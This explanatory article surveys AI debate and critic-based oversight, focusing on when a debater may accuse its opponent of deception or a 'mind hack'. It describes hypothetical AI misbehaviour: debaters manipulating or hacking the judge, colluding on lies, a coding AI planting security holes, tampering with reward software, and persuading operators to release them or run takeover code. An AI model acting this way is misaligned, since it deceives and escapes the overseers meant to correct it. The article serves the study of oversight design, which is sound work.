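# Accusations against the opponent in AI debate and critic-based oversight

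## How AI debate works and what counts as a claim about the opponent

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, who decides which system won. The verdicts serve as the training reward, so each system learns to argue in whatever way wins. The method is safe to the extent that truthful arguments win.

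A debater can make claims about its opponent as well as about the question. It can tell the judge that its opponent dodged a point, wants to deceive, or is about to write something the judge should not trust. Such a statement is a meta-claim, which concerns the other debater's tactics, motives or nature and does not address the question itself. True meta-claims may protect a judge from a skilled liar, but a losing debater risks almost nothing by making false ones, and a judge weaker than both debaters may be unable to tell which are true.

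### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the game in five steps. Both debaters see a question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

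"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to dispute, not every consideration for and against every destination.

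Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Suppose Bob's strategy includes a lie. If Alice can refute it and the judge recognises the refutation, Bob loses debates that he could have had an even chance of winning by answering truthfully. He would gain by switching to the truth, so the lying strategy cannot be part of an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues also hope that self-play, in which a system trains by competing against a copy of itself, can find such equilibria approximately. They hope that debaters at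 equilibrium will be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

"AI safety via debate" supports its case for debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy replaces the judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 or 0. If one debater makes a single statement x, the answer to q is yes when some x makes H(q, x) = 1. Questions of this form make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If a second debater can reply with y, the first can guarantee a win only if some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y. Allowing a polynomial number of turns extends this to all of PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

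Counting primes is an example of how debate can expose a false claim. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false and the halves add up to it, at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on down to a single number. The judge only needs to check the addition and test whether that last number is prime. A remark about Alice's character would not affect an algorithm of this kind, but it might affect a human judge. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies.

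The experiment in the 2018 paper also provides no evidence on this point, for a similar reason. Its debaters could only reveal pixels, so neither could accuse the other. The judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits with 59.4% accuracy from six random pixels. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater declared their digits in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels. In informal games, people argued in ordinary language over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues left formal tests to later work.

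*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the judge as a parameter of the game rather than a third player, and the debaters' payoffs depend on that parameter. How the judge reacts to accusations is therefore part of the game's definition. A strategy that is best with a judge who believes unsupported accusations may lose with a judge who ignores them, and vice versa.

### Critics and consultants

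In a simpler arrangement than debate, one model writes an answer, a second model trained or prompted as a critic points out flaws in it, and the judge reads both texts before deciding. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language announcement of the method, starts from this idea of asking an AI to find the flaws in a proposed action. Irving and colleagues go further because a flaw that the critic reports may itself be mistaken, so the criticism must be criticised in turn, which leads to debate. In a debate, the answering model can reply to an accusation of deceit, but if the exchange ends with the critic, the accusation stands unless the judge sees through it alone.

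Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge for an answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The gap between the judge's accuracy in the two settings measures what the opponent contributes. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's work with human debaters in late 2019, describes an early plan with a similar baseline, which was how often judges were right after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. Because a consultant has no opponent, it has nobody to accuse, and nobody warns the judge about it.

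### What a debater can say about its opponent

Meta-claims differ in what they assert, and so in what a judge could check.

The easiest meta-claims to check concern tactics visible in the transcript. Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, with one debater honestly defending the correct answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. They saw dishonest debaters ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them and change the meaning of key terms. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the melting iceberg's density varied from place to place. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question to regain control. A judge who hears "my opponent did not answer" can scroll up and check. Shifts of meaning are harder to expose. One argument about an iceberg with air inside it used "the iceberg" to mean the ice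 and air together at one step and the ice alone at another. Explaining the switch took a long, awkward sentence, which Barnes and colleagues report did not seem to work reliably, so a meta-claim that is true and checkable can still fail with a judge who is short of time.

A judge can't verify a claim about motive ("she says this to distract you") by checking whether the opponent's statement is true and relevant, because neither check shows why the opponent made it. Motive is also a poor way to tell the debaters apart, because the reward gives both the same one. Barnes and colleagues told their judges that both players were doing their best to be convincing, and that exactly one was trying to be helpful and truthful. The accusation "my opponent is deceiving you" tells a judge with that instruction nothing new, since the honest and dishonest debaters can both make it.

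"My opponent is misaligned" is a claim about the opponent's nature, here that it has aims its developers did not intend. In self-play, the accusation tends to apply to the accuser too, since both debaters may run on the same weights and would then probably share any flaw. The judge cannot settle this from the transcript alone. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numerical states behind its earlier statements. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial for the debater to discover, "if not to refute". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a debater uses transparency tools to inspect the opponent's internals and wins by presenting evidence of problematic cognition. That would give the judge something to check, provided that the judge can read the evidence or has reason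 to trust the tool.

A judge can check a prediction about the opponent's next statement one turn later, but it is less clear what a correct prediction proves. Philosophers discuss a similar move called evidential preemption, which follows the pattern "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Endre Begby argues that such an announcement can change how a listener ought to treat the opponents' testimony when it arrives. *Against Evidential Preemption* (2026) disputes this conclusion. A judge in a debate can at least compare how likely honest and dishonest debaters would have been to make the predicted statement. It counts against the opponent only if a dishonest debater would have been more likely to make it.

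A debater may also demand that the judge stop reading the other side. The demand asserts nothing by itself, so it relies on some further claim to persuade the judge. The most serious such claim is that the opponent is attempting a mind hack, an output that controls the judge's decision by some means other than giving good reasons. The judge can examine any grounds the debater gives for that claim. But a judge who stops reading loses the chance to see whether the warning was right and to read any refutation the opponent was about to offer.

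### Bare and substantiated accusations

Any of these claims can come with or without support. A bare accusation, such as "Alice is being evasive", gives the judge nothing to check. A substantiated accusation points to something checkable, such as a quoted sentence and the error in it. "I asked Alice whether 'the iceberg' includes the air, and she replied that the question was badly framed" is substantiated because the judge can find the question and the reply.

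A substantiated accusation can still be false, but quoting the disputed sentence lets the judge find out that it contains no error. A bare accusation carries no comparable risk for the accuser. Barnes and colleagues hoped that if a dishonest debater refused to give a clear answer, the honest one could show the judge the refusal by quoting it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges for probabilities so that they could express low confidence when a debate gave them no useful information. A judge with that option can leave their probability unchanged after a bare accusation.

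### Poisoning the well

Poisoning the well, or discrediting a speaker in advance so that listeners discount whatever the speaker says next, is an old tactic. Its name comes from a quarrel between Charles Kingsley and John Henry Newman, a Catholic priest and convert. *The Writing of the 'Apologia'* recounts that Kingsley wrote in a magazine review at Christmas 1863 that truth for its own sake had never been a virtue with the Roman clergy, and cited Newman as his authority. Newman protested, and Kingsley wrote a letter of regret to the magazine, but he then renewed the attack in *What, Then, Does Dr. Newman Mean?*

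In *Mr. Kingsley's Method of Disputation*, a pamphlet of April 1864, Newman first objected that Kingsley kept changing the charge. Kingsley called him a knave or a fool, and could fall back on either when Newman had disproved the other, so he never had to commit himself to "a definite accusation". That objection is about bare accusations, while Newman's complaint about poisoning the well is about timing. In the passage that Fallacy Files' *Poisoning the Well* reprints, he accuses Kingsley of trying "to poison by anticipation the public mind against me" and to make readers mistrust anything he might say in reply. A good defence was of little use to Newman, because Kingsley treated skill in argument as a sign of dishonesty. When Newman argued that Kingsley had not believed his own accusation, Kingsley attributed the argument to "cunning sleight-of-hand logic".

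Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyses the fallacy as a tactic for silencing an opponent. Two parties have agreed to discuss an issue, and one improperly prevents the other from putting forward the arguments that would move the discussion along. On this account, the tactic is wrong because of its effect on the discussion, so a speaker could presumably commit the fallacy with a true remark as well as a false one.

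Scientific American reports Walton's view that a personal attack is valid when the claims about someone's character or actions are relevant to the conclusion. Reminding an audience of an actor's religion before they see his film is not valid, since his religion has no bearing on his acting. What counts as relevant is open to dispute. *Poisoning the Well and Epistemic Privilege* uses a debate about affirmative action on a South African campus to challenge Walton, and proposes that a proper analysis should state when it is legitimate to make a participant's background an issue.

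In AI debate, the relevance of a debater's honesty depends largely on what the judge has to take on trust. It doesn't affect the strength of an argument whose steps the judge can follow. But when a debater reports a measurement or summarises a document that the judge cannot see, the judge is relying on the debater's word, so evidence that the debater has lied is a legitimate reason for doubt.

### An ice cube with a bubble in it

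One of the puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used is about an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same when the ice melts. By Archimedes' principle, a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Physics Van's *Floating Ice*, a University of Illinois answer to the version without a bubble, explains that melting does not change the weight of the ice, so the meltwater exactly fills the space that the cube had displaced. A bubble only makes the cube float higher. Suppose the ice weighs 90 grams and occupies about 98 cubic centimetres, and the bubble adds another 10. The cube then has 90 cubic centimetres below the waterline, because that much water weighs 90 grams, and 18 above it. Without the bubble, 90 would still lie below and only 8 above. Either way, the ice melts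 into 90 cubic centimetres of water. Physics Van's *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007) adds that the water shrinks slightly as the ice cools it, which the puzzle ignores.

Alice argues that the water level stays the same. Bob argues that it falls because the bubble takes up room under the water, and when the air escapes, the water drops into the gap. Then he warns the judge that Alice will cite Archimedes to distract from the bubble.

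Bob's physics fails once the judge asks how much the cube weighs before and after melting. His warning predicts that Alice will cite Archimedes, and her next statement will confirm this. But an honest debater defending the right answer would almost certainly cite Archimedes too, so on the comparative test the confirmed prediction doesn't count against her. Bob also claims, without evidence, that she does it to distract. His mention of the bubble gives the judge one thing to check, which is whether Alice addresses it. If she explains that the bubble makes the cube ride higher without changing its weight, the only part of Bob's charge that could have counted against her fails. The risk is that the judge, having seen Bob predict her move correctly, also believes him about her motive.

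Bob could have substantiated his accusation by waiting for Alice to write that melting leaves the weight unchanged, quoting that sentence, and objecting that it leaves out the escaping air. He would still be wrong about the water level, but Alice could answer that ten cubic centimetres of air weigh about a hundredth of a gram.

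## The case for letting debaters warn the judge

Bob's warning about Archimedes was false, but a debater can also warn the judge truthfully. Irving and colleagues rely on such warnings in one of their most worrying cases, where a debater can talk its judge into something dangerous. A judge weaker than both debaters may not recognise such a mind hack while reading it. But the opponent is about as capable as the hacker and reads every statement, and Irving and colleagues argue that it "can win by pointing out the malicious attempt".

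A judge may want this help even when the manipulation is not superhuman. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says it is well documented that reinforcement learning from human feedback can encourage models to mislead their evaluators. This common method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

### Why exposing a hack pays

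The zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to warn the judge about Alice, even if he doesn't care about the judge's safety. Suppose the judge heeds Bob's warning with probability p, and Alice's hack always works otherwise. Bob is certain to lose if he keeps quiet. If he speaks, he wins with probability p and Alice wins with probability 1 − p. Alice would win about half her debates by arguing honestly against an equal, so the hack gives her a lower chance of winning than honesty once p exceeds one half.

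Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, to make the contest friendlier, but concluded that this would probably make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance. The debaters could also collude on lies that sound consistent, and neither would have a reason to expose them because both would share the reward.

Short statements give Bob time to warn the judge. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to hack a person, though they report no experiment that tests this. If a hack takes many statements, Bob can reply between them. Alice might praise the judge's instincts, then say that experts look down on people like the judge, and finally ask the judge to trust a feeling over Bob's arithmetic. Bob can quote the first two statements before she makes the third. In a speech of two thousand words, she could make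 all three before he replied.

The judge also needs a reason to act on the warning. If Bob shows that Alice has been appealing to the judge's vanity, the judge still doesn't know what happens to the water level and may let Alice win because her answer sounds right. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player has revealed, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. The debate still trains Alice not to mislead. Because the instruction applies to behaviour that a debater has revealed, it favours substantiated accusations over bare ones.

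Bob needs to expose only one of Alice's arguments as misleading to win, however many she has made. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this rule unintuitive. If Alice makes an emotionally convincing point and a less convincing one, and Bob shows that the less convincing one is misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the emotionally convincing one.

Some warnings have to come before the judge reads the material they concern. When an answer is too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page summary of whether quantitative easing (bond-buying by central banks) works, the debaters reveal small parts of it. If Bob's answer would have bad consequences, Irving and colleagues expect Alice to be able to warn the judge safely while most of it stays hidden. Refuting it line by line would show the judge the dangerous lines.

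### Evidence from inside the opponent

A transcript does not record what Alice believed when she wrote her statements. Chess players likewise see the board but not each other's thoughts. Irving and colleagues propose letting the debaters see each other's activations. Bob would then receive Alice's as an extra input, and the two would be closer to one system competing against itself.

The training procedure has to treat those activations as fixed. Backpropagation, the method that adjusts a network's weights, traces how each internal number affected the result. If it could trace a path from Alice's activations into Bob's replies, training could adjust her activations to make him argue badly.

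Spotting a lie this way doesn't refute it, but it can help Bob refute it when the lie concerns something checkable. In the prime-counting debate, if Bob can see that Alice knows her figure for the upper half is false, he can attack that half at once. The judge doesn't need to look at any activations, because the arithmetic is enough to show that the figure is wrong.

A mind hack might consist entirely of true sentences, which would leave Bob with no false claim to attack. The activations would then have to serve as evidence of what Alice was trying to do, and the judge would need some way to interpret them.

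Bob must also want to use what he sees. A commenter in *Scalable oversight*, an online discussion of methods for supervising stronger models, objects that debating over weights or activations does nothing for inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its training rewarded. The proposal assumes that debaters aim to win, and the commenter sees nothing in it that ensures this. If Alice and Bob share weights and both prefer deceiving the judge to winning, Bob can stay silent even when he sees clearly that Alice is lying.

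### Rewarding proof of manipulation

A more direct proposal is to reward one AI for persuading a human that another AI is being manipulative. Tom Davidson described it in an October 2022 draft and published a revised version as *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2023). He suggests that the accuser could support its case with interpretability (methods for reading what a network is computing) and cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues had already worked on cross-examination for debate. One side questions separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, then shows the judge any inconsistency in their answers.

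Davidson's example shows how a judge could test a claim about motive. A coding AI gives reason X for the way it wrote some code, and a critic suspects that it wanted to plant a security hole. Suppose the AI left out a check on incoming data and gave speed as its reason. The critic makes two copies of the AI as it was just before it wrote the code. The first copy gets the same task in a slightly altered codebase, where leaving out the check would save time but open no hole. If speed was the real reason, this copy should leave out the check again. The second copy gets a codebase where leaving out the check would open the hole but speed doesn't matter. If this copy still leaves out the check, it probably has another reason.

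A coding AI facing many such tests can't just misbehave whenever it sees a chance. Davidson argues that it would need a consistent way of choosing code that it expects to eventually introduce unnoticed holes, which is much harder. But the critic has to restore an earlier state of the AI and change its task without making the change obvious, and a judge reading an ordinary transcript can do neither.

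Some accusations will still be hard to settle, and Davidson suggests putting a lot of effort into a few. The overseers draw 100 accusations of manipulation at random, investigate each until they know the truth, and reward whichever AI was right. A false accuser loses reward in every case they investigate, however persuasive it was. If 1% of the sampled cases involve real manipulation, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the rate is one in a thousand, as in Davidson's example of 1,000 harmful tricks among a million tasks, the chance is about 10%. These odds would improve if critics mostly accused the guilty, since the sample comes from accusations. But Davidson concedes that a model could escape detection by lying very rarely, when the stakes are high.

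He also expects the investigations to become very difficult when advanced AIs argue about technologies or programming languages that people don't know. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks whether the approach works in philosophy, where people lack both a list of statements they are sure of and a clear idea of which arguments count as manipulation.

Most of Davidson's post is about a complementary plan to learn in advance what manipulation looks like. Developers would train AIs in a secure setting to persuade people of statements already known to be true or false, study the techniques the AIs used, and train narrow detectors to recognise them. A judge could then learn from a detector that, in similar contexts, deceptive AIs used a certain technique three times as often as truthful ones. A judge who initially put the chance of deception at 50% should raise it to 75%, while one who started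 at 10% should raise it only to 25%. People could check the threefold figure against a random sample of cases, which they cannot do with Bob's claim that Alice is being deceptive.

### What a ban on accusations would remove

A critic that only looks for mistakes will sometimes also reveal something about the writer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques by imitating examples. The critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Some were ordinary mistakes by models or human writers, and others were flaws that people had planted to mislead the reader. Finding a planted flaw gives the reader evidence about the writer, even if the critic doesn't mention the writer.

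Suppose a summary of a drug trial makes the drug look better than it is. A critic might write that the summary omits the side effects, that it quotes half a sentence and drops the half that mentions them, that all four of its omissions favour the drug, or that the author is trying to sell the drug. The first remark is about the text and the last is about the author's motive. The remark about the four omissions is hard to classify, because the judge can check it by counting, but it matters mainly for what it suggests about the author.

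A rule against all meta-claims would probably forbid that remark, or leave critics unsure whether they could make it. The judge might then treat the four errors as unrelated slips and trust the rest of the summary. If the judge only has time to check four of the four hundred sentences, the pattern in those errors is the best available guide to the other 396.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models may have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not express as critiques. A ban would make critics leave out even more. But the study concerns flaws in texts, so it is only indirect evidence about how people respond when a critic accuses the author.

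### Honest debaters and sudden defections

Irving and colleagues admit a tension in relying on warnings. A debate system may be safe because its debaters stay honest throughout training, or because one debater corrects the other when it suddenly starts to deceive on a large scale. They write that a system protected only by honesty is probably not stable under large disturbances, and that the ability to correct such deception then fails.

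The paper also describes how honesty could weaken that ability. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they no longer get practice at exposing lies and may forget how. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. The judge could also lose practice, since a judge who has read thousands of honest debates has seldom had to act on a true warning.

Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles, though Irving and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed. Davidson suggests a similar remedy for human overseers, who may get lazy if the AIs they check are almost always truthful. He would occasionally insert an AI that tries to deceive them.

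A participant in *The AI debate debate*, an Alignment Forum discussion, argues that it seems much harder to keep a system's internal environment totally sanitised than to keep it competitive enough that misaligned agents gain no advantage. This supports relying on correction, and therefore on debaters who are free to warn the judge.

Hacks have to be caught while they can still be corrected. Irving and colleagues note that developers may be able to spot early hacks safely, for instance if one debater begins to win every time it speaks first. But this fails if the first successful hack frees a misaligned system. They raise a similar worry about the software that runs the debate. One debater, Alice, might break into it and change the rewards so that she and her opponent, Bob, both win forever. Bob can win by exposing the attempt while it is under way, but once it has succeeded he gains nothing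 by warning the judge.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, makes a narrower claim. It claims only that, in low-stakes contexts, debate with continued training would make the systems pursue the intended goal well enough if several other requirements are met, including good human input and guarantees about how thoroughly training explores alternative strategies. The claim does not cover a hack that frees the system on its first success.

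### The judge the argument needs

The case for warnings depends on judges believing true warnings more readily than false ones. Suppose a judge believes 80% of warnings, whether true or false, and Bob warns in every debate. If Alice tries to hack the judge, she wins the 20% of debates in which the judge ignores Bob's warning. If she is honest, the judge still ignores the warning only 20% of the time, and she then has an even chance of winning, so she wins 10% of debates. Bob's warnings therefore give her a reason to hack the judge. A losing debater has a strong incentive to issue false warnings, and neither Irving and colleagues nor Davidson measured how well judges can tell them from true ones.

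## The objection that a losing debater can cry manipulation

If Bob tells the judge that Alice is being evasive, the judge can check by reading her next message, but if he warns that the message will take over the judge's mind, the judge can't check without reading the very message he warned against. Wei Dai raised this problem in 2019, in an exchange with Michael Cohen about a design that did not originally involve debate.

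*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) described an algorithm that, under four assumptions, would in the limit reach human-level intelligence without seeking power in the outside world. A human operator sits in a closed room with the AI, reads its messages and enters its rewards. The AI can earn no more reward in that episode once the operator leaves. Dai objected that such a system would learn to give whatever answers sounded best to the operator. Cohen suggested asking it in one episode how to build a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence), and in the next why that plan would fail. Dai replied that the AI would also choose its second answer to sound good, so the operator would have to ask what was wrong with that answer, and so on through an exponentially large tree of arguments. Cohen then turned the design into a debate by proposing a second copy of the AI, whose reward would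 be one minus the first copy's.

Dai asked what the judge should do when a debater who is about to lose claims that the other side is attempting a mind hack and will soon take over the judge if he or she reads any more of its output.

Suppose Bob has argued in the ice cube debate that the water level falls. The judge starts asking what the cube weighs before and after melting, and Bob sees that he will lose. He writes that Alice's messages are building up to a mind hack and that the judge must not read any more of them. If the judge asks him how her earlier messages form part of an attack, Bob can invent a story and, as Dai noted, mix in a mind hack of his own. If the judge asks Alice for her side and Bob is right, her reply may complete the hack. The judge takes the same risk by ignoring Bob and reading on. But if the judge obeys him, Alice never gets to explain why the bubble makes no difference.

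Bob needs very little evidence if the harm he describes is large enough. Suppose a judge considers a mind hack a thousand times worse than a wrong verdict, and is sure that Alice's reply would prevent a wrong verdict if it isn't a hack. That judge should still stop reading if the chance of a hack is above one in a thousand. So Bob can succeed without convincing the judge that Alice is probably hacking, and making the danger sound worse helps him.

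### A 25% chance for the accuser

Cohen first answered that the 2018 debate paper already dealt with the problem, because its main claim was that misleading a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do so. Dai did not see how that would stop a losing debater from making the accusation. Cohen then suggested that if a debater proposes that the judge stop reading the other side, the judge should stop and flip coins to give the accuser a 25% chance of winning.

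This means the judge doesn't have to decide whether the accusation is true. It also means that a false accusation hurts any debater who would otherwise have more than a 25% chance of winning. If Bob expects to win 40% of the time, accusing Alice would lower his chance by 15 percentage points.

Dai replied by asking what happens when the accusation is true. Suppose Alice is trying to hack the judge, and Bob notices every time and says so. The judge then stops reading her arguments and flips the coins, and she wins 75% of the time. If she argued honestly against an equally skilled opponent, she would win only half the time, so she does better by attempting the hack, even though it always fails.

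Dai thought this might lead to a race to hack the judge first. When Alice starts a hack, Bob can ask the judge to stop and accept a 25% chance of winning, or he can try to hack the judge before she finishes. Asking the judge to stop is better for him only if his chance of winning the race is below 25%. Two evenly matched debaters would therefore both keep going until one of them controlled the judge. If moving first or second gave Alice more than a 75% chance of winning the race, Bob would ask the judge to stop, and she would still win 75% of the debates.

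The rule gives a losing debater the same incentive. If Bob has a 10% chance of winning the argument about the ice cube, a false accusation raises his chance of winning to 25%, and a real hack that forces Alice to call for a stop raises it to 75%.

### Why changing the percentage does not help

Neither Dai nor Cohen worked out the effect of other percentages. Let q be the accuser's chance of winning once the judge has stopped reading. The accused then wins with probability 1 − q, so q must be at least 1/2 for a hack that the opponent always blocks to bring no gain over honest argument.

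Suppose a debater would win with probability w if the debate continued, and with probability q after making a false accusation. The debater gains by accusing whenever w is less than q. If q is 50%, a dishonest debater who would have won 10% of the time wins 50% of the time instead, and the honest opponent drops from 90% to 50%. Whoever falls behind will make the accusation, and the verdict will give no evidence about which answer is right. If q is 60%, even a debater with a 55% chance of winning gains by accusing, so both sides want to accuse first and the debate may end before anyone has argued about the question.

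Lowering q protects honest debaters from false accusations but makes hacking more attractive. No single value of q deters both false accusations and hacking, because Alice receives the same 1 − q whether she was manipulating the judge or explaining Archimedes' principle.

These figures assume that Bob notices every hack in time. Suppose he notices a fraction d of them and the rest succeed. Alice's chance of winning by hacking is then 1 − dq. If Bob notices 80%, q has to be at least 62.5% to remove her gain. If he notices fewer than half, Alice still gains by hacking, even when a successful warning wins him the debate outright.

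The rule would work better if true and false accusations led to different results, but someone would have to find out which were true. Davidson's proposal to investigate a random sample of accusations could help. Suppose investigators establish the truth in 40% of cases and award the debate to whichever side was right, and in the other 60% the accuser wins with probability one sixth. A hacker whom the opponent always catches then wins 50% of debates, no more than by arguing honestly against an equal. A false accuser wins 10%, no more than a losing debater's existing chance. But 40% is a lot of cases to investigate, and a smaller share would be enough only if the penalty for a proven false accusation, or a proven hack, were greater than the loss of one debate. The investigators would also have to read the messages that Bob called dangerous.

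### Requiring the accuser to argue

Cohen replied that he had offered the 25% rule to explain why a debater wouldn't simply claim to see a hack, whereas Dai was now asking why a debater wouldn't attempt one. As a fallback, Cohen proposed that the judge refuse to stop reading and demand that the accuser "use their words" and find the holes in the opponent's argument. If the accuser still convinced the judge after more back and forth, the opponent would be punished. Cohen described the coin-flipping rule as a more moderate version of this demand.

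To meet the demand in the ice cube debate, Bob has to point to something manipulative in Alice's messages, but she has written only that melting does not change the weight of the ice. If he quotes that sentence, the judge can see that it is true and harmless, which counts against his accusation. If he quotes nothing, the debate continues and he loses.

Cohen acknowledged that this depends on the 2018 paper's assumption that exposing a hack is the easier task. Dai answered that the assumption rules out a large class of possible flaws in the judge. He compared them to a buffer overflow in a network stack, the software that handles a computer's incoming messages. A program with this flaw stores a message in a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. An attacker can send a message that is too long, so that the excess overwrites other parts of memory and gives them control of the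 program. The attack works as soon as the program processes the message, so a second message explaining the attack would not prevent it. If human judges have a flaw of this kind, Bob's arguments cannot protect them while they keep reading what Alice writes.

Dai could not find an argument for the assumption in the 2018 paper. He asked Cohen whether he had reasons to believe it, or knew any way to verify it without putting a person in front of such a system. Cohen had little to add, and wondered whether Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, was more confident than he was.

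The best response to a warning therefore depends on the sort of hack. If Alice is relying on flattery or a misleading step in her argument, Bob can explain the trick and the judge can safely keep reading. If she is exploiting something like a buffer overflow, the judge has to stop, and Bob may be unable to show why in terms the judge can check. A judge who always insists on an explanation has no defence against the second sort, but one who always stops lets any losing debater avoid defeat by alleging manipulation. Nobody has shown whether people have flaws of the second sort. The comparison with a buffer overflow is less speculative when the judge is a language model, since such models are known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its instructions or training.

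Dai himself was more worried about something less exotic, such as an AI talking its operator into a world view on which the operator should be very generous with rewards, or giving a series of answers that felt extremely insightful and made the operator want more. He put the probability that hypnosis or something like this would be the AI's best way to earn reward at more than 0.9, if both the answers and the episodes were long enough. He was talking about a single AI with no opponent. In a debate, Bob could at least dispute the claims that made up such a hack, but by the time he did, the judge might trust Alice too much to listen.

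### Making it safer to keep reading

A demand to stop reading is hard to ignore because a hack of the judge might be catastrophic. If a hacked judge could do nothing worse than return a wrong verdict, the judge could risk hearing Alice's answer. Dai asked whether debate would become safe in practice if the debaters and the judge were in a box and opening its door ended the episode. Cohen thought that adding two more parts of his own design would make this setup much the same as his proposal.

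Cohen returned to the idea in 2020 in *The AI debate debate*. His main concern was that either debater could gain by getting the operator to run code that would seize control of the world, remove the operator and declare that debater the winner. If the debate ends before the judge leaves the box, running the code afterwards can't affect the result. Cohen also considered starting with short debates and lengthening them until they just became useful, but he warned that the length at which a debate becomes dangerous may vary greatly by topic.

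Cohen did not expect an opponent to protect the judge much. He compared the debaters to two equally matched basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides, where whoever scores first takes over the world. Each time they shoot, the balls are supposed to collide above the hoop and bounce away. Cohen thought somebody would probably score, provided the shot wasn't too difficult. The risk grows with the number of attempts. If each hack has a 95% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is about 64%.

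One defender of debate replied that if an AI could easily kill its operators to win a debate, somebody else's AI had probably already killed them for their money. On this view, people who cannot protect themselves from an AI in a laboratory they control could not protect themselves from AI systems outside it either. Cohen disagreed because he thought the leading projects might be months ahead of the rest, and careful control of their own systems could be decisive during that time. If Cohen is right, the precautions around the judge matter even when the opponent is as capable as the hacker.

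Even with a box, a debater still has a reason to hack the judge to win the verdict, and the judge eventually leaves the box. Dai feared that the judge might then spread bad but extremely persuasive ideas. In the 2019 exchange, Cohen had suggested dividing the room in two so that a second operator, whose only power would be to end the episode, could watch the first for signs of hypnosis. Cohen proposed this for a single AI, but in a debate it would have the further advantage of leaving the decision to stop to someone who gains nothing from stopping.

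Cohen also expected to improve the arrangement by trial and error, because a hypnotised operator would not be a catastrophe. Dai objected that if there are many forms of mind hacking and a few are catastrophic, developers who block each form as they find it and run the system again are more likely to reach a catastrophic one than developers who abandon the design after the first hack. Cohen was not persuaded, because an AI that hacks its operator for reward within the episode isn't trying to cause harm outside it, and he thought a catastrophe was unlikely to happen by accident.

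### A tug-of-war over the judge

The disagreement came up again in May 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. One commenter expected that the debaters, the model simulating the human judge, or all of them together would talk a human into letting them out. The commenter also found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up conveying subtle truths about alignment to the judge, and thought a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" was more likely.

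The commenter traced part of the disagreement to different expectations about AI progress. The sketch assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman. The commenter doubted that there would be a long stable period between AI competent enough to help with alignment research and AI that is radically superhuman. If that period is short, debate may work on systems that contribute little but fail on the more capable ones that matter.

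One of the sketch's authors called these doubts sensible and was also "pretty unsure" that debaters would converge on honesty. The author wanted to see experiments once language models had become somewhat better at debating, but thought honesty more likely to win in recursive debate, where the dispute narrows step by step to a single subclaim. A single manipulative move can lose a recursive debate, because the debater can't bury it among many other claims as a speaker can in an ordinary debate between people.

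This helps against real manipulation if judges recognise it when the opponent points it out. It also makes accusations more valuable, because if exposing one manipulation is enough to win a debate, a debater can also win with one false accusation that the judge believes. The format favours honesty only if judges are better at recognising manipulation than debaters are at faking evidence of it, which is close to the assumption Dai had questioned six years earlier.

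UK AISI's sketch makes a related assumption explicit by requiring "good human input". UK AISI expects random errors by judges to cancel out over training, so its concern is systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions. On this account, occasional misjudgments of a warning in either direction would not be a serious problem, but a judge who reliably stopped reading whenever a debater announced a mind hack would be, because a losing debater could exploit that habit in every debate.

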